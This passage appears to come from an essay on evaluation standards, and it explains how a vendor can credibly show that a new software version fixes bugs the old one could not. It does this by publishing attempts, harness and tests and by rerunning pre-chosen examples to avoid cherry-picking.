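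The hospital software company could meet the standard with either of the two bugs that only the new version fixed. It would have to publish the number of attempts, the harness, the limits and the tests. Because its code is private, it would also need to reproduce the bug in a small public program or let an outside engineer inspect the original.

A vendor with access to thousands of pilot tasks will find a few where, by luck, the old version failed every time and the new one succeeded every time, just as it can find lucky customers. The remedy is to choose the example first and then run both versions on it again. If the old version keeps failing and the new one keeps succeeding, the new version can do something the old one could not, at least on that problem.
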